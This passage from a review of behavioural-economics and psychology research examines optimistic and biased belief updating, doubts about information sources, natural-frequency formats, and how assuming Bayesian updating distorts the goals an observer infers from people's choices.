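Optimistic updating needs a similar change to the exponent rule. If A is the outcome the person would prefer, then

log posterior odds of A = d × log prior odds of A + c(good) × λ after good news

log posterior odds of A = d × log prior odds of A − c(bad) × λ after bad news

where λ is the size of the signal's log likelihood ratio. The person is optimistic if c(good) is larger than c(bad), even if both are below 1.

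Möbius, Niederle and colleagues estimated these weights in work they later published as *Managing Self-Confidence*. Participants took an IQ test and estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They then received four signals about whether they had, each 75 percent accurate, and gave a new estimate after each one. In the 2014 version of the paper, the weight was 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.03. The estimate of d was 0.98.

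If such a person starts at 50 percent, one piece of good news would move them to 57 percent, when it should move them to 75. One piece of bad news would instead move them to 45 percent. After two of each, they would be at 55 percent, although the signals cancel out.

Over many signals, the difference between the weights affects who learns the truth. People in the top half receive good news three times in four. On average, each signal moves them about a third as far as it would move a Bayesian. People in the bottom half receive mostly bad news, which they discount more heavily, and they learn at about an eighth of the Bayesian rate. If the weights stayed the same with signals less than 61 percent accurate, people in the bottom half would on average become more confident that they were in the top half. (The weights would probably change, since people give weak signals more weight than strong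 ones.)

The participants also did the task for a robot whose initial chance of scoring well matched their confidence in themselves. They underreacted less to news about the robot and showed no asymmetry between positive and negative signals. But this result comes from a sample that excluded anyone who had ever updated in the wrong direction or had never updated in the right one. With everyone included, participants gave more weight to positive signals even about the robot. The published paper describes both biases as substantially weaker for the robot, but not absent.

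Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and on how attractive others found them. Participants had ten hypotheses to consider instead of two. Their answers were fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news they paid little attention to the strength of the signal, updated far less predictably and became averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the signal made no difference. Benjamin reports that the asymmetry held for beauty but not for intelligence, so the study doesn't straightforwardly replicate the IQ result.

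### When only money is at stake

Beliefs about oneself are difficult to study because a person's score affects which signals they receive and may be related to how they update. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2020) avoided this problem by using urns and money. The 222 participants, in London and Berlin, learned the prior probability that an urn was the mostly blue one, which ranged from one sixth to five sixths. They then saw five balls and gave an estimate after each. For some participants, little depended on which urn it was. Others would receive £10 if it was the mostly blue one and £0.10 if it was not, so a blue ball was good news.

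These stakes affect what people say as well as what they believe. Participants also earned money for accuracy, so someone who stood to win £10 if the urn was blue could hedge by understating the probability that it was blue. To correct for this, Barron had everyone report probabilities they already knew, under the same payments, and measured how far each person's answers differed from the known values. He also described the payments in two ways, one of which made the opportunity to hedge less obvious. The table gives the corrected estimates, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.12.

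| | Weight on a blue ball | Weight on a red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| £10 if blue, payments shown together | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| £10 if blue, payments shown separately | 1.14 | 1.11 |

None of the differences between blue and red is statistically significant. Barron also found no effect of the stakes when comparing people who had the same prior and saw the same first ball, without assuming any formula. When Barron estimated the weights person by person, most people's two weights were close together, so the averages are probably not hiding optimists and pessimists who cancel each other out.

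Barron's experiment would probably have missed a gap as small as the 0.10 in the IQ study. But good news in that study had 1.6 times the weight of bad news. With weights near 1, the same ratio would mean a gap of nearly 0.5, which Barron should have seen easily. His results therefore suggest that a £10 prize does not distort beliefs in the way that an IQ score may, but he did not test stakes large enough to change someone's life.

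### Why the economic experiments disagree

Benjamin, who calls the evidence "rather muddy", counted eleven economics papers on whether people respond more to good news or to bad news, including an early version of Barron's. Three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news (in one of them only when people faced losses), and five found no difference.

Differences in design do not explain why the experiments' results conflict. Some experiments gave people two hypotheses and others gave them three or ten, but results conflict even among those with two. They also conflict among the experiments in which people started from their own beliefs rather than a probability the experimenter supplied.

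Confirmation bias might explain some of the results. Most people who take an IQ test may already think they did well, so praise would also confirm what they believe. But Eil and Rao's study and the IQ study both found optimistic updating without finding confirmation bias. Eil and Rao suggest that what looks like confirmation bias may instead be optimistic updating, because people like to be right and may treat any supporting evidence as good news.

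Experiments with slot machines have come closer to separating the effects of convictions and wishes. Participants repeatedly chose between two machines with unknown payout rates. They learned more from results that were better than expected than from worse ones, which looks like optimism. But when Palminteri and colleagues also showed participants what the other machine would have paid, they learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. Both tendencies favor the choice participants had just made, so the overall pattern looks more like confirmation bias than a general preference for good news.

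Coutts's main design was similar to the IQ study's, with signals that were 67 percent accurate, but his participants responded more to bad news. He compared beliefs about people's own qualities, about money and about neutral facts, and found updating equally asymmetric in all three. If people respond unevenly even when they have no reason to prefer either answer, their wishes cannot be the whole explanation. Without a neutral control, researchers could easily mistake this asymmetry for optimism or pessimism.

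### The dispute over optimism about life events

Psychologists mostly use another design, and nearly all of them find optimistic updating. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people in a brain scanner how likely they were to experience each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, participants saw the average probability of that misfortune for someone in similar circumstances. They later estimated all 80 probabilities again.

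The news counted as good if the average was lower than the person's own estimate. Each percentage point of difference was then associated with a revision of 0.72 points, compared with 0.33 points when the average was higher. All 19 participants showed this asymmetry, and it remained after adjustments for how common, familiar or upsetting the events were. Participants remembered good and bad figures equally well. Activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of bad surprises, but less closely in people with a more optimistic temperament. Sharot and colleagues concluded that optimism persists because the brain registers bad news less fully.

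The experiment has no clear Bayesian answer. An average is evidence about a particular person's risk, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the person already knew about themselves and about the average.

Suppose a woman thinks that the average risk of an illness is 20 percent and that her family history halves her own risk, to 10 percent. When she learns the true average, whatever it is, she halves it to get her new estimate.

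| True average | Classified as | Gap from her first estimate | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Good news | 5 points | 2.5%, down 7.5 points |
| 15% | Bad news | 5 points | 7.5%, down 2.5 points |
| 40% | Bad news | 30 points | 20%, up 10 points |

She would look like a strong optimist even though she treats all three figures the same way. She moves by 1.5 times the gap after the good news, and by only a third of it after the worst news. In the middle row she even lowers her estimate after "bad" news, because the average was lower than she had thought. Someone who believed their risk was twice the average would tend to show the opposite pattern. The design may therefore exaggerate optimistic updating if most participants think they are safer than average. Adjusting for the true averages does not solve this, because the distortion depends on what each participant thought the average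 was.

Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that methodological flaws in this kind of study produced the asymmetry. Garrett and Sharot replied the following year that the asymmetry remains when researchers address those flaws.

Benjamin raises a further problem. Whether the news is good or bad depends on the participant's own first answer, and people who are optimistic about a risk may also be more certain about it, which would give them good reason to revise less. Kuzmanovic, Jefferson and Vogeley dealt with this by inventing the averages, adding a random number to each person's estimate or subtracting one from it. Chance then decided who got good news, and they still found the asymmetry. This is the best evidence for optimistic updating of this kind. But random figures alone would not fix the problem in the table, since the woman would respond to an invented average just as she would to a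 real one. Researchers would also need to know what she had thought the average was.

The psychology experiments nearly all agree, but most of them share a design, so their agreement is less persuasive than it looks. The economic experiments have a clearer standard of correctness but reach conflicting results. People may well give good news more weight than bad when updating some beliefs about themselves, but the evidence does not support a single ratio of those weights for everyone.

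### When beliefs depend on what a person wants

Barron points out that standard models of updating assume people's beliefs depend only on their information, not on the rewards they would receive if one thing or another were true. The expected utility formula relies on this separation.

Confirmation bias of Rabin and Schrag's kind leaves this separation intact. Two agents who perceive the same signals reach the same belief, whatever they want. Optimistic updating does not. If p(s | S, U) is the probability that someone with utility function U gives to state s after signal S, expected utility becomes

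EU(a) = Σ p(s | S, U) U(a, s), summed over the states s

and U now appears twice.

In the earlier umbrella example, one walker lost two units of utility by getting soaked and another lost ten. Suppose both think the chance of rain is 20 percent, then see a forecast that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. The correct probability is now 50 percent, and the walker who hardly minds rain will believe this if they have no reason to resist the forecast. If the one who hates rain gives bad news a weight of 0.3, they will believe 27 percent. Their dislike of rain makes a soaking worse but also makes it seem less likely, and these effects push their decision about the umbrella in opposite directions. An observer trying to work out which kind of walker this is therefore needs to pair each candidate utility function with its own belief, instead of assuming the same belief for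 both.

In the IQ study's theory, agents enjoy thinking well of themselves and choose in advance how much weight to give good and bad news. More optimism is pleasant but leads to worse decisions. The best compromise is to discount all news somewhat, which limits the damage to decisions, and to discount bad news more than good. This matches the experiment, where both weights were far below 1. The theory also implies that the size of the bias should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

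If beliefs are pleasant or painful in themselves, people may also choose not to learn something. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, refuse an accurate and inexpensive test for it. Someone who cared only about outcomes and updated by Bayes' rule would have no reason to avoid free information, because at worst they could ignore it. An observer who assumed that people reason this way might conclude that those who refuse the test don't care about the result, though they may be refusing because they care about it so much.

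## Whether the measured errors are errors of updating

Experimenters call an answer biased if it differs from the one Bayes' rule gives for the facts in their instructions. But the person may have used the rule correctly with a different idea of how the signals arise. The measured bias may also come from the formula the researcher fitted, or from the way the question presented the numbers. These explanations can fit the same answers but predict different behaviour in a new situation.

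### Correct updating on a different model

The diner whose confidence fell only from 50 to 40 percent knew what dark windows meant, but an observer who had only her two answers could not tell that she knew. Someone who applied Bayes' rule but thought dark windows were just 1.5 times as likely on a closed evening as on an open one would give the same answers. That person has a misspecified model, meaning one that leaves out the process that produced the data.

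More complicated errors can have the same explanation. The patient with c = 0.8 and d = 0.5 went from a 5 percent chance of illness to 57 percent after a positive test and 4 percent after a negative one. The test was right 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule would give the same two answers if she thought the test detected only 26 percent of cases and gave false alarms to 1 percent of healthy people.

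Noor and Yang review results on when some model of the signals can justify a person's beliefs. With two hypotheses, Shmaya and Yariv's 2016 result implies that such a model exists whenever the prior lies between the possible posteriors. A patient who ignores the base rate completely fails this condition, because she moves from 5 percent to either 90 or 10, both above her prior. Molavi (2025) gives a weaker condition for cases where researchers see only the posteriors that actually occur. The condition is that people do not, on average, come to believe something they had ruled out. The patient could meet it, because she might have expected a third kind of result that never came.

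Almost any set of beliefs can therefore be described as Bayesian, so calling someone Bayesian means little without other evidence about their model, such as their forecasts. For example, the patient who thinks the test rarely detects illness should forecast a positive result about 2 percent of the time, whereas the correct figure is 14 percent.

Betting plans can also provide evidence. Ghirardato proved that keeping to one's plans implies Bayesian updating. All the probabilities in the proof, including those of the signals, come from the person's own choices between bets. The proof therefore shows that an expected-utility maximiser with consistent plans acts like a Bayesian with some subjective view of the signals, though that view may be wrong.

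Suppose a man draws one red chip from one of Edwards's urns and becomes 60 percent confident that the urn is the mostly red one, when he should be 70 percent confident. Before the draw, he could have bought two tickets, one paying $100 if the urn is mostly red and the chip is red, and the other paying $100 if the urn is mostly blue and the chip is red. The tickets were worth $35 and $15. If he valued them at $30 and $20, he updated correctly from mistaken beliefs about the urns, because those values imply odds of 3 to 2 after a red chip. If he valued them at $35 and $15 and still moved only to 60 percent, he made an error of updating, because his own values implied 70 percent.

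### Doubts about the source

Noor and Yang think that analysts who can choose any model of the signals can explain away a bias too easily. They require a plausible reason for the person's model, and the one they propose is that people do not completely trust what they hear about the signals:

p(A | S) ∝ ( τ × stated p(S | A) + (1 − τ) × alternative p(S | A) ) × p(A)

Here τ is the person's trust in the stated account, and the alternative is their own theory of how else the signal might arise. Noor and Yang prove that if people respond to how rare a signal is, and not only to the ratio of its probabilities, but keep the other main properties of Bayes' rule, then they must update by this formula. Their τ and their alternative must also stay the same for every account the source might give.

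Noor and Yang illustrate this with a text message asking for money. Suppose a family member would send one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and an acquaintance with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases, so a recipient who started at 50 percent and fully trusted these figures would be 67 percent sure that either sender was in need. Now suppose the recipient allows a 1 percent chance that the message comes from a scammer, who would be certain to send it either way. The recipient is still 66 percent sure about the family member, but only 50.2 percent sure about the acquaintance. The acquaintance was so unlikely to ask for money that a scam explains the message better, and the recipient's confidence that it is genuine drops from 99 to about 1.5 percent.

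When the alternative is uninformative, as it is with the scammer, people underreact to every informative signal, and they underreact more to rarer ones. This fits Saeed's finding that people update less on rare signals. Overreaction is harder to produce, because the alternative has to be a more informative version of the stated signal. Suppose someone hears that a signal has probabilities of 70 and 30 percent under the two hypotheses, but thinks it equally possible that they are 90 and 10. They will move from 50 to 80 percent instead of 70. But if the stated probabilities are 95 and 5 percent, the same suspicion makes them underreact, moving to 92.5 percent instead of 95.

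Noor and Yang prove that, with at least four hypotheses, underreaction to surprises can hold for every account a source might give, but overreaction cannot. Signals can then favour the hypotheses in too many patterns for one alternative to sharpen them all. With two hypotheses and signals that always point the right way, however, someone who suspects that the signals are infallible will overreact to all of them.

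Limited trust can also look like confirmation bias. Suppose a student is 90 percent sure that her research is good, and her supervisor's feedback is right 80 percent of the time. She gives that 80 percent figure a 50 percent chance of being correct, and otherwise thinks the feedback is worthless. Criticism surprises her, so it lowers her trust in the figure to 34 percent, while praise raises it to 60. Her confidence in her research therefore rises to 91.4 percent on average, when it should average 90. However, limited trust cannot explain why supporters and opponents of a policy move further apart after reading the same mixed evidence, unless the two sides have different beliefs about how evidence can mislead.

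People do seem to have such doubts. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 percent of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information they received.

But doubts about where the chips came from explain some of the urn results better than others. Benjamin's estimates imply that after drawing one red chip from one of Edwards's urns, people are about 64 percent confident that the urn is the mostly red one. A Bayesian would give the same answer if they thought there was a 30 percent chance that the draws came from an unrelated source with equal numbers of red and blue chips. After eight red chips and four blue ones, this Bayesian would be 83 percent confident, which is close to the 70 or 80 percent that people usually report.

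However, a large sample should restore the person's trust. In the card-deck problem with 40 a's and 20 b's, the sample is about 30 times as likely to come from deck A as from an even mix of cards, so the person should be 99 percent sure of deck A. The median answer was 70 percent. Mistaken beliefs about how much samples vary explain this answer better than distrust does, and they are also errors in the person's model rather than in the updating rule.

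Doubt about the source can nearly reproduce the results of Augenblick and colleagues' card experiment. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the stated accuracy is right (τ = 0.8), and otherwise assumes cards are 64 percent accurate, would answer 57 percent after a card with a stated accuracy of 55 percent, and 85 percent after one with a stated accuracy of 90 percent. The rule fitted to the data gives 56 and 83 percent. But this person would also answer 53 percent after a card from one of two identical decks, where nearly all participants answered exactly 50.

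### Learning from the size of a surprise

Even people who trust a piece of news may not know how much it matters. Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Huge if True*, using company earnings. An investor learns that earnings beat analysts' forecasts by some percentage of the share price, called the surprise, and has to estimate the return on the shares:

return = multiplier × surprise

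The investor knows how large returns usually are, but not the size of the multiplier, so the surprise is also evidence about the multiplier. A surprise of 5 percent and a multiplier of ten would mean a 50 percent return, which is very unlikely, so a surprise that large suggests a smaller multiplier. A tiny surprise suggests a larger one. If returns follow a bell curve and the squared multiplier has a gamma distribution, the Bayesian estimate after a surprise s is

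A b s / √( 1 + κ b² s² / (2σ²) )

where b is the typical multiplier, σ is the standard deviation of returns, κ measures uncertainty about the multiplier, and A is a number above 1 that grows with κ.

Suppose b is 10, σ is 5 percent and κ is 1. After a surprise of 0.1 percent, the investor expects a return of 1.1 percent, whereas a known multiplier of ten would imply 1 percent. After a surprise of 1 percent, the investor expects 6.5 percent instead of 10 percent, and after a surprise of 5 percent, 7.9 percent instead of 50 percent. As κ grows, the response to small surprises becomes steeper and the response to large ones flatter. In the limit, the investor reacts only to whether earnings beat or missed the forecasts.

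An analyst who assumed the multiplier was known would conclude that this investor overreacts to small news and underreacts to large news, though the investor makes no mistake. Augenblick and colleagues explain a similar pattern by cognitive imprecision, in which people roughly estimate a signal's strength from a separate cue, whereas this investor's cue is the size of the news itself.

In December 2024 Graeber and colleagues ran an experiment with 896 US adults who had trading accounts. Participants forecast how the shares of five real companies would react to earnings figures that the researchers had chosen at random. About half of them had to read irrelevant company history and answer within 40 seconds. This pressure reduced people's sensitivity to earnings news by about a quarter overall, but raised it by about a quarter for surprises of up to 0.02 percent. If the pressure had only made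 people less attentive, their sensitivity to these small surprises should have fallen too.

Graeber and colleagues found a similar pattern in 224,350 earnings announcements by US companies between 1984 and 2023. They measured uncertainty about the multiplier by the range of values that a company's accounts could support, given how the market valued its industry. The table shows how many percentage points the five-day return rose with each extra 0.1 points of surprise, and how that changed when this uncertainty was one standard deviation higher.

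| | Percentage points of return |
|---|---|
| Average response | 0.197 |
| Change with more uncertainty, all surprises | −0.029 |
| Change with more uncertainty, surprises up to 0.23% | +0.088 |
| Change with more uncertainty, larger surprises | −0.013 |

Prices should later have reversed if investors in hard-to-value companies had overreacted to small surprises, and kept moving in the same direction if they had underreacted to large ones. Graeber and colleagues found no sign of either. However, the pattern in investors' reactions appears among profitable companies but not loss-making ones, and the estimate has the opposite sign for the smallest third of companies. The estimate also comes mainly from comparisons between industries, which may differ in other ways. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it shows only that forecasts changed in the predicted way, not that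 they were correct.

### Biases created by the analysis

Some apparent biases may come from the researcher's model. In the slot-machine experiments by Palminteri and colleagues, people seemed to learn more from results that favoured the choice they had just made. The researchers drew this conclusion by fitting a learning rule to people's choices:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

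Researchers code a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then fit one learning rate, α, for results that are better than expected and another for results that are worse. They assume that each rate stays constant. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that this assumption can make an unbiased learner look biased.

Suppose a Bayesian starts by considering every payout rate for a machine equally likely. After t results, their estimate is (wins + 1) / (t + 2). A first win moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, a third of the way to 1, and a first loss moves it a third of the way to 0. The learning rate after t results is 1/(t + 3) for both wins and losses, so after 20 results, the next one moves the estimate only 1/23 of the way to 1 or 0.

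Godara simulated Bayesian agents who saw the results of both machines, and fitted the usual rule to their choices. The fitted rates showed both a bias toward good news and a confirmation bias, although the agents had neither. These biases appeared because the agents switched machines less often than an unbiased learner with a constant rate would. Late results barely change a Bayesian's estimates, so the agents tended to stay with one machine. To match this behavior, the fitted rule had to give less weight to losses on the chosen machine and wins on the other.

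Godara also refitted the data from Palminteri and colleagues. The Bayesian model averaged 22.1 on a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A model with confirmation bias averaged 23.3, and an unbiased model with a constant learning rate averaged 24.6. Without the penalty, the model with confirmation bias fitted better than the Bayesian one. Godara suggests that people may combine some bias with a falling learning rate, and does not conclude that they are Bayesian.

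Offering a third machine could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the first two machines each pay out half the time. A Bayesian's estimates will approach 50 percent for both, while a biased learner might rate a favourite machine at 70 percent. Each learner then gets to know a third machine that pays out 60 percent of the time, and chooses between it and their favourite. The Bayesian would usually take the new machine, while the biased learner would usually keep the favourite.

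This criticism does not apply to experiments in which people state their beliefs, but researchers can misinterpret those experiments if they leave a bias out of the model. Suppose someone reacts correctly to most draws but too strongly when the last three are the same colour. A researcher who estimates only c and d may find a c above 1 and conclude that the person overreacts to evidence in general.

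In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) estimated many biases at once. In Maastricht, 88 participants each completed 30 tasks with urns in which 1 to 99 percent of the balls were red. They saw one to three draws, then reported their best guess of the percentage and how uncertain they were, which together gave a full probability distribution. After three, five or seven more draws, they reported again. Distributions give two equations for each update instead of one, which makes the biases easier to separate. In half the tasks, participants earned a cent for every red ball in the urn, so they had reason to hope for red.

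Gonzalez-Fernandez fitted several models to each person's answers, adding effects of wishes, confirmation and streaks separately and together. The table shows how often people classified as having a bias under one model lost that classification when the next model added another type of effect. It also shows how many people had each bias in the full model. Here the hot-hand fallacy means overreacting to a streak.

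| Bias | Classifications lost | People with the bias in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Overinference | 32.5% | about 27% |
| Hot-hand fallacy | 7.2% | about 65% |
| Base-rate neglect | 1.9% | about 31% |

Adding an effect for streaks eliminated 52.4 percent of the overinference classifications. This does not prove that those classifications were wrong, but it suggests that much of what looks like general overinference may be overreaction to streaks. That would still be an error, but one that occurs only after a streak.

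Participants differed widely, and only one had no detectable bias in the full model. When Gonzalez-Fernandez pooled all the participants, base-rate neglect was statistically significant in both the simplest model and the full one, but overinference was significant only in the simplest. These pooled results are weak evidence. For blue balls, the estimated weight on the evidence barely changed between the two models, and it lost significance mainly because its standard error nearly doubled. The pooled models also explained less than half a percent of the variation in participants' answers.

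### Percentages and natural frequencies

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people often fail at probability problems because of how researchers present the numbers. Suppose 1 percent of women screened for breast cancer have it, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm to 9.6 percent of the women without cancer. Few people can work out from this how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

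*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* shows how Gigerenzer and Hoffrage restated the problem in counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the other 9,900, 950 test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, or 7.8 percent, have cancer.

Such counts are called natural frequencies, because people would get them by counting cases as they occurred. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review the debate in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that the mind evolved to work with counts of events, not percentages. They compared a person facing percentages to a calculator that can do arithmetic but cannot read Roman numerals. They also pointed out that anyone with the counts can ignore the base rate, because the 80 and the 950 already reflect it.

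More people solve Bayesian problems correctly when the information is given as counts (natural frequencies) rather than probabilities. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 48 percent of participants in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 study answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 22 percent with probabilities. Among the managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the figures were 39 and 20 percent. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports that the benefit extends beyond problems with one test and two possible diagnoses.

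But most people still fail to solve the problems when given natural frequencies. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) cite a meta-analysis that found success rates of 24 percent with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. In their own study, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before trying to solve the problem.

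Gigerenzer also argues that if probability applies only to repeated events, as some statisticians hold, nobody can be wrong about the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that this view would excuse someone who gave a probability of 99 percent to both an event and its opposite. The view also doesn't excuse bad bets. When Kahneman and Tversky described a woman called Linda who sounded like a feminist, most participants preferred to bet that she was a feminist bank teller rather than that she was a bank teller, although the second bet wins whenever the first one does.

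Kahneman and Tversky also disputed Gigerenzer's claim that base-rate neglect disappears when participants draw the samples themselves. They cited several experiments in which people made real random draws and still underweighted the base rate. In Gigerenzer's own experiment, the answers for all six informative descriptions departed from Bayes' rule in the direction Kahneman and Tversky's theory predicts.

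Learning from experience did not remove the bias either. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower, participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and found out after each one whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Participants were then asked how often each symptom went with the rare disease, and they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

Kahneman and Tversky agreed that counts can help, and had found this themselves in 1983, but they explained it differently. They thought counts make it easier to see that one group contains another. To test this, they asked people how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Of those who answered both questions, 64 percent gave consistent numbers. Counts did not prevent the error when different people answered each question and so could not compare the two.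 The median answer was then between 13 and 20 for bank tellers, but more than 50 for feminist bank tellers.

Fenwick and colleagues note that the two explanations overlap considerably and that neither explains everything. Training improves performance even when problems are stated as probabilities, and a minority of people solve such problems without help.

The dispute is partly about different tasks. In the natural-frequency version of the screening problem, someone has already combined the base rate with the test's accuracy, and the reader only has to pick the right counts. In practice, people often learn how common a disease is from one source and how accurate a test is from another, and have to combine the two themselves. The format of the numbers also cannot explain much of the bias in urn experiments, where participants often know the contents as counts.

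### The errors that remain

Base-rate neglect holds up best against all three explanations. It persists when people draw real samples or learn from experience, and it rarely disappears when researchers allow for other biases. A wrong model of the signals cannot easily explain it. In Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment, people given a prior of 50 percent treated five heads in ten spins as uninformative, but people given a prior of 90 percent reacted as if the same result favored tails by 6 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a signal does not depend on the prior, so no single view of the coin fits both groups. Participants may have doubted the 90 percent they were given, but the sequential experiments suggest that people also discount beliefs they formed themselves. The size of the effect is less certain, since some studies found no drop in belief after uninformative evidence.

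People underinfer in the sense that their answers are too moderate, but their updating rule may not be the cause. Much of the underinference could come from doubts about the source when people see a single signal, and from mistaken beliefs about samples when they see a large sample. The evidence that people overreact to signals in general is weaker, because it depends heavily on which other biases the researcher accounts for. Confirmation bias is similarly uncertain when researchers infer it from repeated choices by assuming a constant learning rate.

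The cause of an error matters when circumstances change. Suppose two women both say 64 percent after one red chip from Edwards's urns. One gives all evidence a weight of 0.7. The other uses Bayes' rule, but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the chips come from an unrelated source with equal numbers of red and blue. The table shows what each would believe in other situations. For the gold chip, the unrelated source is assumed to produce one 5 percent of the time.

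| Evidence for the mostly red urn | Correct belief | Evidence weight of 0.7 | Doubts about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red chip | 70% | 64% | 64% |
| One red chip that she draws herself after checking the urns | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| One gold chip, if the urns contain 0.7% and 0.3% gold | 70% | 64% | 54% |
| Eight red chips and four blue | 97% | 91% | 83% |

Letting the women inspect the urns would correct only the one with doubts. Restating the percentages as counts would help neither woman, though it might help someone who had misunderstood the percentages. An observer who had seen only their answers after one red chip would think the women were alike and expect them to bet the same amount after a gold chip.

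## How a wrong updating rule distorts inferred goals

An observer who wrongly assumes that a person updates beliefs in a Bayesian way will attribute the wrong belief to that person, and must then infer a distorted goal to explain the person's choice. A model of a single yes-or-no decision shows the size and direction of this distortion.

### The act-or-decline model

Suppose a person can act or decline. Acting gains them a if some hypothesis is true and loses them b if it is false, while declining changes nothing. Chen and colleagues use this set-up as the simplest case in their work on detecting bias. If the person gives the hypothesis probability p, acting is worthwhile when pa is greater than (1 − p)b, which means the odds, p/(1 − p), must exceed b/a. The ratio b/a describes what the person wants. Someone with a ratio of 1 acts whenever the hypothesis is more likely than not, and someone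 with a ratio of 3 acts only when they are more than 75 percent sure.

A Bayesian acts when λ + ρ exceeds κ, where λ is the log likelihood ratio of the evidence, ρ is the log prior odds and κ is ln(b/a). A person who follows the exponent rule instead acts when cλ + dρ exceeds κ.

Now suppose an observer knows the evidence and the prior, and finds the point at which the person is indifferent between acting and declining. Assuming Bayes' rule, the observer takes κ to be λ + ρ. It is really cλ + dρ, so

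inferred κ − true κ = (1 − c)λ + (1 − d)ρ

The observer's error is the gap between the correct log odds and the person's own. Anything else that caused the same gap, such as the person's doubts about the source of the evidence, would mislead the observer just as much.

When c is below 1 and d is 1, the error has the same sign as the evidence. Suppose an investor with a c of 0.5 is considering buying shares in a company that she thinks is equally likely to succeed or fail. Losing money if it fails would be three times as bad for her as making money if it succeeds would be good, so she needs odds of 3 to 1 to buy. Because she takes the square root of every likelihood ratio, she buys only once the evidence favours success by 9 to 1. The observer infers a b/a of 9.

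She also owns shares in a second company, whose odds of success she put at 9 to 1 before bad news arrived. She keeps the shares until the news favours failure by 9 to 1, when the correct odds of success are even, so the observer infers a b/a of 1. Her values are the same in both cases and she learns too slowly in both, but to the observer she seems far too cautious about buying and oddly relaxed about holding. The observer might conclude that she has grown attached to the shares she owns.

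Chen and colleagues make the opposite inference from this kind of choice. In their example, a bag holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Someone takes out a coin, flips it once and gets heads. They can then pay $1 to flip it again and receive $1.40 if it lands heads. The chance of another head is 76 percent, so the bet gains 6 cents on average. If a person who cares only about average winnings turns it down, Chen and colleagues conclude that the person's belief has barely moved from the prior. An observer who assumed the person followed Bayes' rule would instead conclude that they mind losing a dollar at least 1.25 times as much as they like winning one.

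### Adding noise

To allow for noise in the person's choices, let the probability of acting rise smoothly with their log odds:

P(act) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β(cλ + dρ − κ) ) )

Suppose the observer sees many decisions with the same prior but different evidence, and fits this formula with c and d both set to 1. The log odds of acting form a straight line in λ, with a slope of βc and an intercept of β(dρ − κ). The observer reads the slope as β and the intercept as β(ρ − κ). Matching the two gives

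inferred β = βc

inferred κ = κ/c + ρ(1 − d/c)

or, in terms of the ratio itself,

inferred b/a = (b/a)^(1/c) × (prior odds)^(1 − d/c)

A person who underinfers therefore seems more erratic than they are and seems to have different values. The observer's formula fits their choices perfectly, so more decisions of the same kind only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. If the prior also varies and c does not equal d, the formula no longer fits perfectly, and the observer has a chance to notice the mistake.

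These results depend on where the noise enters the model. The formula above adds it to the log odds, as if the person read the evidence slightly differently each time. Evans and colleagues, like most people who use noisy-rational choice, add it to expected utility instead, so that the log odds of acting are β(pa − (1 − p)b). The point of indifference stays the same, but the line becomes a curve that levels off at βa when the evidence conclusively supports the hypothesis and at −βb when it conclusively contradicts it. Even someone who underinfers is nearly certain at these extremes, so their choices there reveal the true a and b.

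The table compares the two kinds of noise for a person with even priors, a c of 0.38 and a true b/a of 2. The observer sees how often this person acts after a signal for the hypothesis, and how often they act after an equally accurate signal against it.

| Accuracy of the signals | Inferred b/a, noise on log odds | Inferred b/a, noise on expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 5.2 |
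| 99% | 6.2 | 2.7 |

If choices are modeled with noise on expected utility, strong evidence nearly removes the error in inferred goals. This happens only because people in the model sometimes choose wrongly even when the right choice is obvious, and do so less often when more is at stake. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, doubt that people behave this way. They would not expect an emergency doctor to randomly leave untreated some patients who are clearly having heart attacks.

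### A bettor who seems too cautious

The 6.2 in the table is 2 raised to the power 1/c, where c is 0.38, Benjamin's estimate for paid urn experiments. A person with these stakes should bet once they are 67 percent sure, but seems to the observer to wait until they are 86 percent sure. With Edwards's urns, a Bayesian would bet on the mostly red urn as soon as red chips led blue by one. This person waits for a lead of three, and the observer attributes the delay to a strong fear of losing.

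If the true ratio were 1/2, the observer would infer about 1/6.2 and think the person is reckless. With even priors, underinference leads the observer to exaggerate how much more the person minds one mistake than the other. If the person minds both equally, underinference doesn't affect the inferred ratio.

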